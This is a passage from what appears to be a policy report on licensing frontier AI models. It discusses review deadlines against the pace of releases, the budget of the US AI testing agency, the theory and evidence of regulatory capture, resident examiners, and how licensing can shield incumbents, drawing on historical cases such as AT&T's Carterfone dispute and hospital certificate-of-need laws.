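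In a private hearing, the judge may still hear only from the government and the developer, and both may want the model released. Britain has dealt with a similar problem in immigration cases since the late 1990s by appointing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue against the government. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent without permission, so they may miss an answer the person could have given. This would matter less in AI cases, where the advocate would need help mainly from biologists and security experts, who could also get clearance. The public would have to trust the advocate, but it could at least learn whether the advocate had objected and whether the agency had overruled the objection.

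Much of the secrecy could also be temporary. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once companies have fixed it and users have installed the update, so an agency could publish most of its evidence on cyber risks within a year or two. Instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous much longer, and the public may never see the evidence behind an approval for some biological risks.

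## Review deadlines and the pace of AI development

A public body could meet all six tests for a mandate and still act too late for its decision to matter. Regulators in other industries often take a year or more to decide one application, while frontier developers replace their models every few months.

### How long existing regulators take

New York and Illinois each give their utility commissions about eleven months to decide an electricity rate case. The FDA aims to decide most standard applications for new drugs about a year after the company applies, and priority applications about four months sooner. The FDA's periods don't include the years of clinical trials before the application.

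The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took nearly four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide future applications for new reactors within 18 months. Contested broadcast renewals vary the most in length. The WLBT case took about five years from the viewers' petition to the court's decision to cancel the license. A challenge to RKO General's television license in Los Angeles began in 1965 and ended only when RKO sold the station in 1988.

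Sexton writes that frontier models come out "on a timescale of months". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026. If each version number in between marks a release, the company averaged about one every eight weeks, although some were small updates. Any review law would have to define which updates count as a new model.

### A new model every 90 days

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and applies for approval the same day. With a 45-day review, customers can use the model for 45 days before its successor is ready. By the time a 330-day review ends, the developer has finished three successors.

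| Procedure | Approximate time to a decision | Successors ready by then |
|---|---|---|
| Short AI review | 45 days | 0 |
| Electricity rate case (New York or Illinois limit) | 330 days | 3 |
| Standard drug application | 365 days | 4 |
| New reactor, under the 2025 order | 550 days | 6 |
| Vogtle reactors | 1,410 days | 15 |
| WLBT, from petition to cancellation | 5 years | About 20 |

A regulator with enough staff could review several models at once. Approvals would still arrive every 90 days, but each would be for a model almost a year old. With only one team, the queue would keep growing. After three years, the developer would have submitted 13 models and the team would have ruled on three.

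The comparison is a little unfair to the older regulators. Even a four-year review is short compared with a reactor license, which lasts up to forty years, while a model may lead the field for only a few months. A model that has lost its lead can still be useful, though, and if every developer waits equally long, none falls behind the others. The delay mainly hurts people who would have benefited from the model sooner, and it hurts American developers if their foreign competitors don't have to wait.

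The White House faced this choice when it wrote its voluntary framework. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access before release, which would take up the whole interval in this example. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, Trump rejected a draft hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The signed order allows up to 30 days. That may be enough for technical tests, but a 60-day comment period alone would take twice as long.

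### Models in use before review

The example also assumes that the developer applies immediately and doesn't use the model while it waits. A law that covered only releases would require neither. The developer could start using the model internally on day 0, test it for 50 days and then apply. A 45-day review would then end on day 95, five days after the developer had finished the successor.

During those 95 days, the model could write code, run experiments and produce training material for the next one. If the regulator then refused the release, the company would already have gained much of what it wanted from the model. A 330-day review would make this worse, because the company's staff could be working with models three generations ahead of anything the public was allowed to use, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing a problem.

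In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI wrote that it already saw early signs of AI speeding up AI development. If that continues, the time between new models will shrink, and a review deadline that looks short today could become too long. The blueprint calls for certified assessors to examine powerful internal deployments periodically, but a developer would not need their approval before using a model. The assessors would also have to start without an agreed way to measure how far AI is improving itself.

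Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic voluntarily postponed a release in November 2026 and limited its own employees' use of the model while it strengthened safeguards. The company will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train future ones. Two weeks is long enough to run urgent tests but too short for any public procedure, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

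### When the deadline passes

A law that sets a review deadline also needs a default rule for when the regulator misses it. The law can either treat the model as approved or keep it blocked until the regulator decides. The FDA works under both rules. A company can begin testing a drug in people if the agency misses its deadline for reviewing the trial, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if that decision is late.

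Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could deploy its model "without penalty" if CAISI ran out of time to review it because of a lack of staff or hardware. CAISI could not block a release in any case, but the public would lose the findings that the developer would otherwise have to publish. The blueprint relies on that publicity to put pressure on developers before release.

Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". If five developers submitted models in the same month, an overloaded CAISI would miss deadlines just when it had the most to check. Khan suggests instead giving CAISI a time-limited extension or enough money to finish every evaluation. Khan also sees some merit in OpenAI's design, because it keeps a single government censor from blocking a company's release.

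If permission is automatic once a review deadline passes, developers have a reason to slow the review, for example by answering questions late. American merger law partly solves this problem. Companies planning a large merger must usually wait 30 days, but if the government asks for more information, they must wait until 30 days after they have supplied it.

Automatic permission can also prevent court review. In 2014 the four members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission split evenly over the results of a New England power auction worth about $3 billion. The prices took effect by default, and two years later a federal appeals court held that it could not review them because the commission had not acted. In 2018 Congress allowed courts to review electricity prices that take effect this way, and an AI law with automatic permission would need a similar clause.

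If a model stays blocked when the agency misses its deadline, the agency could stop it without ever giving a reason. A court can order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, but the lawsuit could easily take longer than the model's time at the frontier. A president who can fire commissioners could also leave a commission with too few members to vote, which would approve or block every model, depending on the default rule.

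If the agency misses its review deadline, the rules for release should depend on whether the developer could undo a mistake. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the law could allow a limited release after one short extension, because the developer can still withdraw the model. Weights should stay unpublished until the agency decides, because publication can't be undone.

### CAISI's capacity

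How often a default rule applies depends on the regulator's money and staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP, a think tank, counts about $15 million for fiscal year 2026 by including part of a government technology loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also uses the $15 million figure and finds that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

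IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a limited version of its present tasks and $84 million for all of them. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027. That amount would cover the limited version, but IFP's estimates don't include the lawyers, hearing officers and public records that a licensing system would need.

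As a rough calculation, suppose a review takes ten specialists 45 days and five developers each submit a model every 90 days. On average, two and a half reviews would be under way at once, occupying 25 specialists. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the present $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. That would be enough on average, but CAISI would need 50 specialists if all five developers submitted in the same month. Releases do come in bunches. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 less than three weeks apart.

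CAISI also lacks stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their summer models list several flaws that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies kept private, so this is only weak evidence that its testing is worse.

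### Ways to decide in time

Congress could have a regulator license each company once and then inspect it continuously. American nuclear plants are regulated this way, with federal inspectors on site full time. New models would not have to wait for approval, and inspectors could watch internal use as it happened. Anthropic has a private version of this arrangement. Johnson reports that the company has given three outside evaluators, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models. Anthropic invited these evaluators itself, but a law could let the regulator choose them.

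Continuous inspection would take away most of the public's say. People could speak at only one hearing every few years, and it would be about the company rather than any particular model. Inspectors' findings would probably stay confidential, as bank examiners' reports do. Congress could limit the loss by requiring published summaries of the findings and letting outsiders petition to reopen a license.

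A regulator could also approve a range of capabilities in advance. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, so that the manufacturer can make them without applying again. An AI regulator could spend a year deciding how much help a model may give with pathogens or hacking. Any model that tested below those limits could then launch after a check of a week or two, and only models that exceeded them would need a full review.

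IFP expects evaluations to last for many years once CAISI has built them, which would keep the short checks cheap. That seems optimistic when models improve so quickly. A preset range would also miss a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. But this approach preserves more public participation than continuous inspection. People could not comment on each model, but they could help set the limits through a full comment period, hearings or a citizens' panel, without delaying finished models.

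Emergency stops are faster than any approval. Sexton notes that under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. The public has no say before such a stop, but the stop can create time for public comment afterwards. In March 2019, the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. The plane stayed grounded for 20 months, and during that time the Federal Aviation Administration took public comments for 45 days on the changes it planned to require. But the two crashes had already killed 346 people, and an AI regulator that relied on emergency stops could also act too late.

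Congress could instead slow development to fit the review. In the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei described two ways to do this. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block training and deployment until a developer had matching safeguards. He prefers the second and suggested that new legislation could let CAISI decide when a pause is warranted.

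Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly as long as the 45-day review in the example, so at least one leading developer can tolerate such a wait. But Anthropic chose the timing itself, and Amodei suggested it would not stand by while competitors overtook it. A rule for all American developers would remove that worry about American competitors, but not about foreign ones.

If Congress limited each developer to one new frontier model every 180 days, there would be time for a 120-day review of each one, including a 60-day comment period and a short hearing. Slowing development is the only one of these remedies that gives the public time to comment on every frontier model before its release, but patients, researchers and businesses would have to wait longer for better models. The law would also have to require the hearing, because officials who could order a pause in private would slow development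 without giving the public any more say.

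## How regulated companies come to influence their regulators

An agency that licensed or inspected frontier developers would deal with the same few companies every week and with the rest of the public only occasionally. Critics of regulation have long warned that such an agency ends up serving the companies. They call this regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence steers regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. It can produce weak rules, lax enforcement, or strict rules that suit existing companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture does not require bribery.

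A regulator can also agree with a company because the company is right. If a developer shows that a proposed test for hacking ability gives a harmless model and a dangerous one the same score, the regulator should change the test, and the public benefits. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. By that definition, an agency that misses a danger because Congress gave it too few staff has not been captured, unless the industry lobbied to keep its budget small.

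### Stigler's theory

In 1971 most economists explained regulation as the government's attempt to correct market failures. That year George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry usually seeks out regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now cite it for that idea.

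Stigler argued that a government can help companies in ways they can't help themselves, by subsidizing them, keeping their prices up and holding back their competitors. In return, companies offer politicians campaign money, jobs and their employees' votes. Politicians need all three, so they supply the rules that companies want.

Citizens who lose from a rule rarely organize against it, even when they could in principle outspend the companies that benefit. Suppose a weaker testing requirement saves five AI developers $200 million a year each, or $1 billion in total, but exposes 250 million adults to extra risk that each would pay $5 a year to avoid, or $1.25 billion in total. Each company has good reason to spend $10 million on lawyers and lobbyists, while a citizen who spent an afternoon reading the rule would give up more than $5 worth of time. Citizens also benefit from a campaign against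 the rule whether or not they help with it, so most will leave the work to others. Five companies can organize more easily because they can meet and see which of them hasn't contributed.

Stigler's theory predicts more industry victories than actually occur. Congress deregulated trucking in 1980, for example, over the objections of trucking companies and their union. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, had revised the theory in 1976 to allow for such defeats. In his version, politicians balance the industry's support against the votes they would lose by giving it everything it wants, so consumers usually get something.

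AI differs from Stigler's typical case because large majorities already want stricter rules. The companies may therefore lose the public argument over whether to have a law and still do well later, when officials decide how many test questions a model may fail, a decision few voters will follow. The private governance paper predicts that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies will also put pressure on a central AI regulator, since AI threatens their incomes. Such a regulator could protect those groups from AI instead of protecting developers from the public.

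### Information, jobs and shared outlook

An AI regulator would depend on developers for much of its information, including test results, incident logs and explanations of how a model works. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials who recognize their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies for expertise, even though those companies have an interest in the answer. A company can benefit from this reliance without lying, because it can answer every question truthfully and still leave out tests the regulator didn't ask about.

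Many of the academics officials could consult instead also have ties to the industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 2024 article calling for "science- and evidence-based AI policy" did not disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors.

Companies can also gain influence when people move between them and the agency that regulates them, though studies disagree about the effect. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners grant more patents to firms that later hire them. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers through 284 enforcement actions and found that those who left for private practice had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, probably because this showed future employers their skill. An AI evaluator could likewise impress a developer by finding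 a flaw that everyone else had missed. The official who decides whether that flaw should delay a release has more reason than the evaluator to go easy on a future employer.

Lobbyists sell access as well as knowledge. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had worked for US senators. When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by about 24%, although they knew as much about policy as before.

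The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for a subtler influence, in which regulators may adopt an industry's views because they admire its people, socialize with them or identify with them. An official who trained alongside a developer's staff might sincerely share their fear of engineered pandemics and their lack of interest in whether a school can afford the product. This influence is hard to measure, and conflict-of-interest forms won't reveal it.

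### Did electricity commissions lower prices?

Stigler's theory grew out of his research on electricity. In 1962, he and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in states with and without utility commissions at several dates between 1912 and 1937. After adjusting for urban population, income, fuel prices and the share of power from dams, they found no significant effect of regulation on prices. ProMarket (2022) describes this finding as the inspiration for Stigler's 1971 article, and Chicago Booth Review (1993) credits the two works with changing how economists analyze regulation.

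Stigler and Friedland's 1962 finding that state commissions did not change electricity prices is weaker evidence of capture than its reputation suggests. Commissions could have left prices unchanged because they served the industry, or because they tried to serve customers but did not know what electricity should cost. Many cities in states without commissions also controlled prices through the franchises they granted, so the study partly compared state regulation with city regulation.

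Later studies reached different conclusions. Gregg Jarrell reported in 1978 that the states that created commissions early had started with lower prices and profits than other states, and that both rose afterward. This supports Stigler's argument better than his own study did, and is consistent with the fact that Samuel Insull and other electricity executives campaigned for state regulation. In 1980, however, Robert Meyer and Hayne Leland used more recent data and found that commissions did hold prices below what a monopolist would charge, though much more in some states than in others. Commissions with much the same legal powers seem to have served the industry in some times and places and its customers in others.

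### What counts as proof

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard professors, edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) partly because they thought people alleged capture too easily. Carpenter argues that a rule an industry likes is not enough. Someone who alleges capture should be able to show three things:

1. what policy would serve the public interest, stated clearly enough for others to dispute
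2. that actual policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted
3. that the industry sought this change and plausibly caused much of it

*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) gives an AI example that meets only part of this standard. In a white paper, OpenAI urged European officials not to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk in themselves. The EU's AI Act ended up without that classification, so policy moved in the direction the company sought. But the Act put other duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and supporters of strong regulation still disagree about which approach protects the public better. No one has shown how much the white paper influenced the outcome.

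The book also separates strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation worse but people are still safer with it than without it. Weak capture is a reason to repair an agency rather than abolish it, but opponents of an AI agency often argue as if any industry influence would defeat its purpose.

Other failures can look like capture. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many people blamed the oil industry's hold over the offshore drilling regulator, the Minerals Management Service. In a chapter of the book, Christopher Carrigan put more of the blame on Congress, which had told the agency both to collect money from drilling and to police its safety. The US Commerce Department has a similar conflict over AI, since it promotes exports of American models and tests them for danger through CAISI.

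### The channels experts see in AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it (of 17) | How it can work |
|---|---|---|
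| Setting the agenda | 15 | A company publishes its own safety policy, which becomes the starting point for a law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academia | 10 | Companies fund research centers or supply computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | A company withholds details of its training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers |
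| Media | 7 | Companies shape the coverage that officials and voters read |

Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using regulation to affect competition. These opinions came from a small group when there was hardly any AI law to capture. The counts show which channels of influence the experts thought of, so a channel that few mentioned could still be powerful.

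*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence, which is one way they could influence regulation. It counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work.

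Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not gain an information advantage through public comments alone. AI developers may still gain one through other contact with regulators. A developer's most valuable knowledge comes from unpublished tests of its own models, and it can choose which results to share in a private meeting.

### Campaign money and company bills in 2026

AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, according to Schneier and Sanders. The best-known group, Leading the Future, raised $125 million in 2025 from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI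 safeguards.

The industry funded both sides of the argument, and neither side could count on winning. Schneier and Sanders name four Democrats who won Senate seats while campaigning against giveaways to technology billionaires. The industry can still influence a politician who has just won, because it may fund the next opponent. Schneier and Sanders want members of Congress to refuse the industry's campaign funds and stop trading stocks.

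According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. They also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Companies also write proposals for Congress to work from. By August 2026 each of the three leading developers had published a blueprint for a federal law, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, and Anthropic later circulated its draft bill privately. A company that writes the first version of a bill chooses its initial definitions and thresholds. Congress can change them, but everyone else has to argue for the changes.

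The companies can reply that they have asked for binding rules, which an industry trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to do. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* urges Congress to base a national law on the requirements that California, New York and Illinois already share. Anthropic has called for a legal power to block dangerous models. Legislators also need the companies' technical knowledge. Under Carpenter's standard, lobbying for a rule that helps the public is not capture.

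Critics answer that a binding rule can still be weak. ARI found that no existing law or proposal would require a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. ARI also says that all three leading developers have retreated from or found ways around their own safety commitments in the past two years. In a September 16 letter published by ARI (2026), twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. They also want compulsory independent audits.

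The critics have the better argument about who should decide. A developer's expertise is a good reason to listen to it, but its willingness to accept a rule is weak evidence that the rule is strict enough.

### Fees, jobs and rival voices

An AI regulator needs enough money to hire people who can challenge a developer's engineers. If the money comes from Congress each year, companies can lobby for cuts. Congress could instead charge developers a fee and let the agency keep it. In 2024, the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its funding from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote. However, such arrangements take away one of the main ways elected representatives control an agency.

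Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the companies that pay them. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw, and a bank could switch to a different regulator by changing its charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the office's supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual, which supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the office two years later. There are only about five frontier developers, so each might pay a fifth of an AI regulator's budget. The law should therefore set the fee by formula, charge it whether or not the agency approves a model, and give developers no choice of regulator.

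The same problem arises when companies pay private auditors, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with the state's regulator on 473 plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues gave about half of them randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and faced spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and their plants cut pollution. Congress could copy this by having developers pay into a pool and letting the Under Secretary assign the auditors.

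Hiring restrictions are harder to get right. Federal law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave the government. A similar rule for AI would remove the most obvious temptation to favor a future employer. A lifetime ban on working for a developer would go too far, because few people understand frontier models and most of them would refuse a government job that closed off the rest of their careers. A paid one-year ban would cost little compared with the salaries at stake. Recruits who come from a developer should also have to sell their shares in it, since delaying a release could lower the share price.

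Funded opponents of a company, such as the consumer advocates in utility cases, give officials information that the company would not volunteer. The comments that Tran and colleagues studied suggest that universities and civil society groups already have evidence to offer on AI, though not the developers' own test results. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, which draws lessons from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, also calls for binding rules on contact between government and industry. Such rules could start with a public log of meetings, which would cost little.

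A company finds it harder to win over several regulators than one. State-chartered banks in the United States alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so a bank on good terms with its state examiner still has to satisfy a federal one. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that both gave the same banks and found that federal examiners lowered a rating almost twice as often as state examiners.

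Frontier developers already face rules from more than one government. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) wants one federal law to replace such rules because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". That objection is fair when states set conflicting requirements, but much weaker when two agencies check the same company by the same standard, as bank examiners do.

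### Examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, from November 2026, would put federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The document names no author or sponsor, and its publisher is unknown, though the Washington Sun, a news outlet, hosts it online. The framework compares its plan to federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories. Government agencies would first publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards required at each level. The examiners would then have full access to facilities and models, and would review a company's safeguards while it was still building a model.

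There is good evidence that companies behave worse when they are examined less often. In 1983 the office that supervised savings banks in Texas, Arkansas and three nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff quit. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the region's savings banks, which were then examined less often, took more risks and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere.

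Examiners who work inside a company can still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades made by one of its units. More than 100 federal examiners worked at the bank, but none in that unit's offices. Examiners can also grow too close to the companies they supervise. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its failures before the financial crisis. He found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

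The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio while acid ate through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining, but their presence did not help much when officials above them were reluctant to act. The commission had suspected a problem at plants of this type and wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the owner wait until February 2002. Workers found the hole that March. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company money had played a large part in the decision to allow the delay.

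Close contact improves oversight when examiners can look wherever they like, judge what they see against a standard someone else set, and report to people who will act on it. It weakens oversight when examiners rely on the company's goodwill for information, hope to work there next, or know that nobody outside will read their findings. The November framework does well on access. It also does well on the standard, because its hazard scale would leave examiners less to negotiate with the company. But it doesn't limit how long examiners stay, restrict where they work afterward, or require that their findings be published. It would also keep them out of "business decisions", which is risky because halving a safety team or moving a release forward by a month is a business decision.

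Congress could fill most of these gaps. It could limit examiners to two years at one AI developer, which would be long enough to learn the developer's systems and see several generations of models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. A second team, from a different office, could rerun some of the tests without seeing the first results. Congress could also require the regulator to disclose in published summaries when officials overruled an examiner.

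## Whether licensing protects established AI companies from competition

An AI regulator could protect established developers from new rivals even if it avoided regulatory capture. Charging every applicant the same fee and holding them all to the same standard could still leave the largest companies better off.

### How an honest regulator shields incumbents

Some compliance costs are much the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a license holder has to spend $50 million a year on test engineers, secure computers, lawyers and reports. That would be 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue and 50% for one with $100 million. The share would be even smaller for the leading AI companies. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that Anthropic told investors to expect $10.9 billion in revenue in one quarter of 2026. At that rate, $50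 million would be about 0.1% of its annual revenue.

The regulator could set its fee as a percentage of revenue, but most of the cost of licensing comes from evaluating the model. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes as many biologists and as many weeks for a model with a thousand users as for one with a billion.

Delay also hurts small companies more. Policy analyst Dean Ball argues in an essay quoted by Willison (2026) that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before others catch up. Each week of review therefore costs an incumbent money, but the incumbent can keep selling its previous model in the meantime. A startup with only one model and monthly costs of $20 million would spend $120 million during a six-month review before its first sale.

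A regulator also has to decide what counts as safe, and will probably start from what the leading developers already do. In July 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* relayed a report that the government was working with leading laboratories on voluntary cybersecurity standards. A developer that met them could be fairly confident that officials would not object to a release. If such standards called for the kind of filter the laboratories use, a newcomer might have to build one even if it had left hacking techniques out of its training data.

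The strongest protection for incumbents is a law that lets a regulator refuse a newcomer because the market already has enough suppliers. None of the main AI proposals would do this. But *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) suggests that advance approval may depend partly on an industry having few companies, because the regulator has to know who is developing what and observe the tests. An overstretched AI regulator might therefore prefer five developers to fifty, even if Congress had set no limit on the number.

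### AT&T and the Carterfone

For much of the twentieth century, American regulators shielded AT&T from competition and controlled its prices in return. The protection covered the telephones themselves. AT&T's tariff, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, barred customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals (1982), the company had a monopoly on this equipment in Arizona, and the state commission regulated what it charged.

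AT&T defended the ban as a way to protect the network. In 1955 the FCC upheld it against the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. The FCC agreed that the device made calls harder to hear. An appeals court reversed the decision the next year, pointing out that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece.

AT&T kept most of the ban and used it against Thomas Carter, a Texan who sold the Carterfone, a device that let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. The user placed the handset in a cradle, so the device had no electrical connection to the line. By the FCC's count, Carter's company made about 4,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966 and sold 3,500. AT&T warned customers that they could face penalties for using one. In June 1968, the FCC unanimously found that the ban had been unlawful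 from the start, according to its *Carterfone Stay* (1968).

AT&T then allowed outside equipment only if customers connected it through a protective device that AT&T supplied. State regulators sided with AT&T in 1973, when they studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment and concluded that the equipment had harmed telephone service. Five weeks later, according to History of Computer Communications, the FCC reported no statistically meaningful difference in the data between customers' equipment and the telephone company's.

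The FCC eventually replaced AT&T's protective device with a registration program, which survived the last court challenge in 1977. A manufacturer had to show that its product would not harm the network, and could then sell it to anyone. This especially helped modem makers, because AT&T had let customers use competitors' modems on leased lines but not on ordinary dial-up lines.

AT&T's long-distance business also benefited from delay. MCI, then a tiny company, applied in 1963 to build a microwave link between Chicago and St. Louis. The FCC approved the application 4–3 in 1969, and service began in 1972.

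The equipment case is a better argument against letting incumbents define safety than against requiring advance approval, since registration was itself a form of advance approval. Registration opened the market because the FCC limited its review to whether equipment caused harm and did not let AT&T decide. An AI regulator could do the same if it limited its review to whether a model was dangerous and let newcomers prove safety in their own way. That would be harder than for telephones, because engineers in the 1970s knew how to measure a dangerous voltage, while evaluators have no accepted test for loss of control. AT&T also owned the network that its rivals needed to connect to. A company that trains its own model does not depend on OpenAI in that way, although one that builds applications on OpenAI's models does.

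### Certificate-of-need laws for hospitals

Certificate-of-need laws require a hospital to show that its area needs new beds or expensive equipment before it adds them. New York passed the first in 1964, and a 1974 federal law pushed almost every other state to follow. Supporters thought hospitals would fill extra beds with patients who didn't need to be there and pass on the cost. Congress repealed the federal law in 1986, but most states still have some version of these laws. In many of those states, existing hospitals can formally oppose a newcomer's application.

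The laws have a poor record of controlling spending. David Salkever and Thomas Bice compared states between 1968 and 1972 and found that the laws did not reduce total hospital investment. Hospitals added fewer beds but spent more on equipment and new services. In 1998 Christopher Conover and Frank Sloan reported that long-established programs were associated with 5% lower spending per person on acute care but no significant reduction in total health spending. Hospital profits were higher in states with the laws, and spending did not surge in states that repealed them.

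Thomas Stratmann and Matthew Baker studied who gains when states require certificates for medical scanners. Clinics and other providers outside hospitals performed 34% to 65% fewer scans, depending on the type, in states with the requirement than in states without it. They found no measurable effect on hospitals' own scanning. The states may differ in other ways, but these results are what one would expect if the laws protect incumbents.

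The evidence on quality is more favorable to the laws, though it conflicts. Mary Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues studied more than 900,000 Medicare patients who had heart bypass surgery between 1994 and 1999. After adjusting for how sick the patients were, the odds of death were 22% higher in states without certificate requirements. Hospitals in those states averaged 104 bypasses a year, compared with 191 in states that had kept the laws, so their surgical teams got less practice. Vivian Ho and colleagues later followed states over time and found that death rates fell faster in states that dropped the laws, although the advantage didn't last. David Cutler and colleagues found that when Pennsylvania ended its program in 1996, new heart surgery programs moved patients toward better surgeons, a benefit that roughly equaled the cost of the extra programs.

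An AI safety license should keep out fewer companies than a hospital certificate of need, because under AI licensing proposals regulators would decide whether a model is safe, not whether the market needs another supplier. The feature of hospital certificates most worth avoiding is the right of existing hospitals to object to applications. Congress could open AI licensing hearings to people who might be harmed and bar developers from opposing a competitor's application.

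European privacy law is closer to AI in some respects because it governs software. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 websites used when the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, sites had cut the number of vendors serving European visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep large vendors, and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the effect had faded by the end of that year, though it persisted in advertising. The law did not require vendors to have a license. Websites apparently preferred large companies when they were unsure what the law required, and a bank choosing an AI supplier might do the same.

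### The argument as critics apply it to AI

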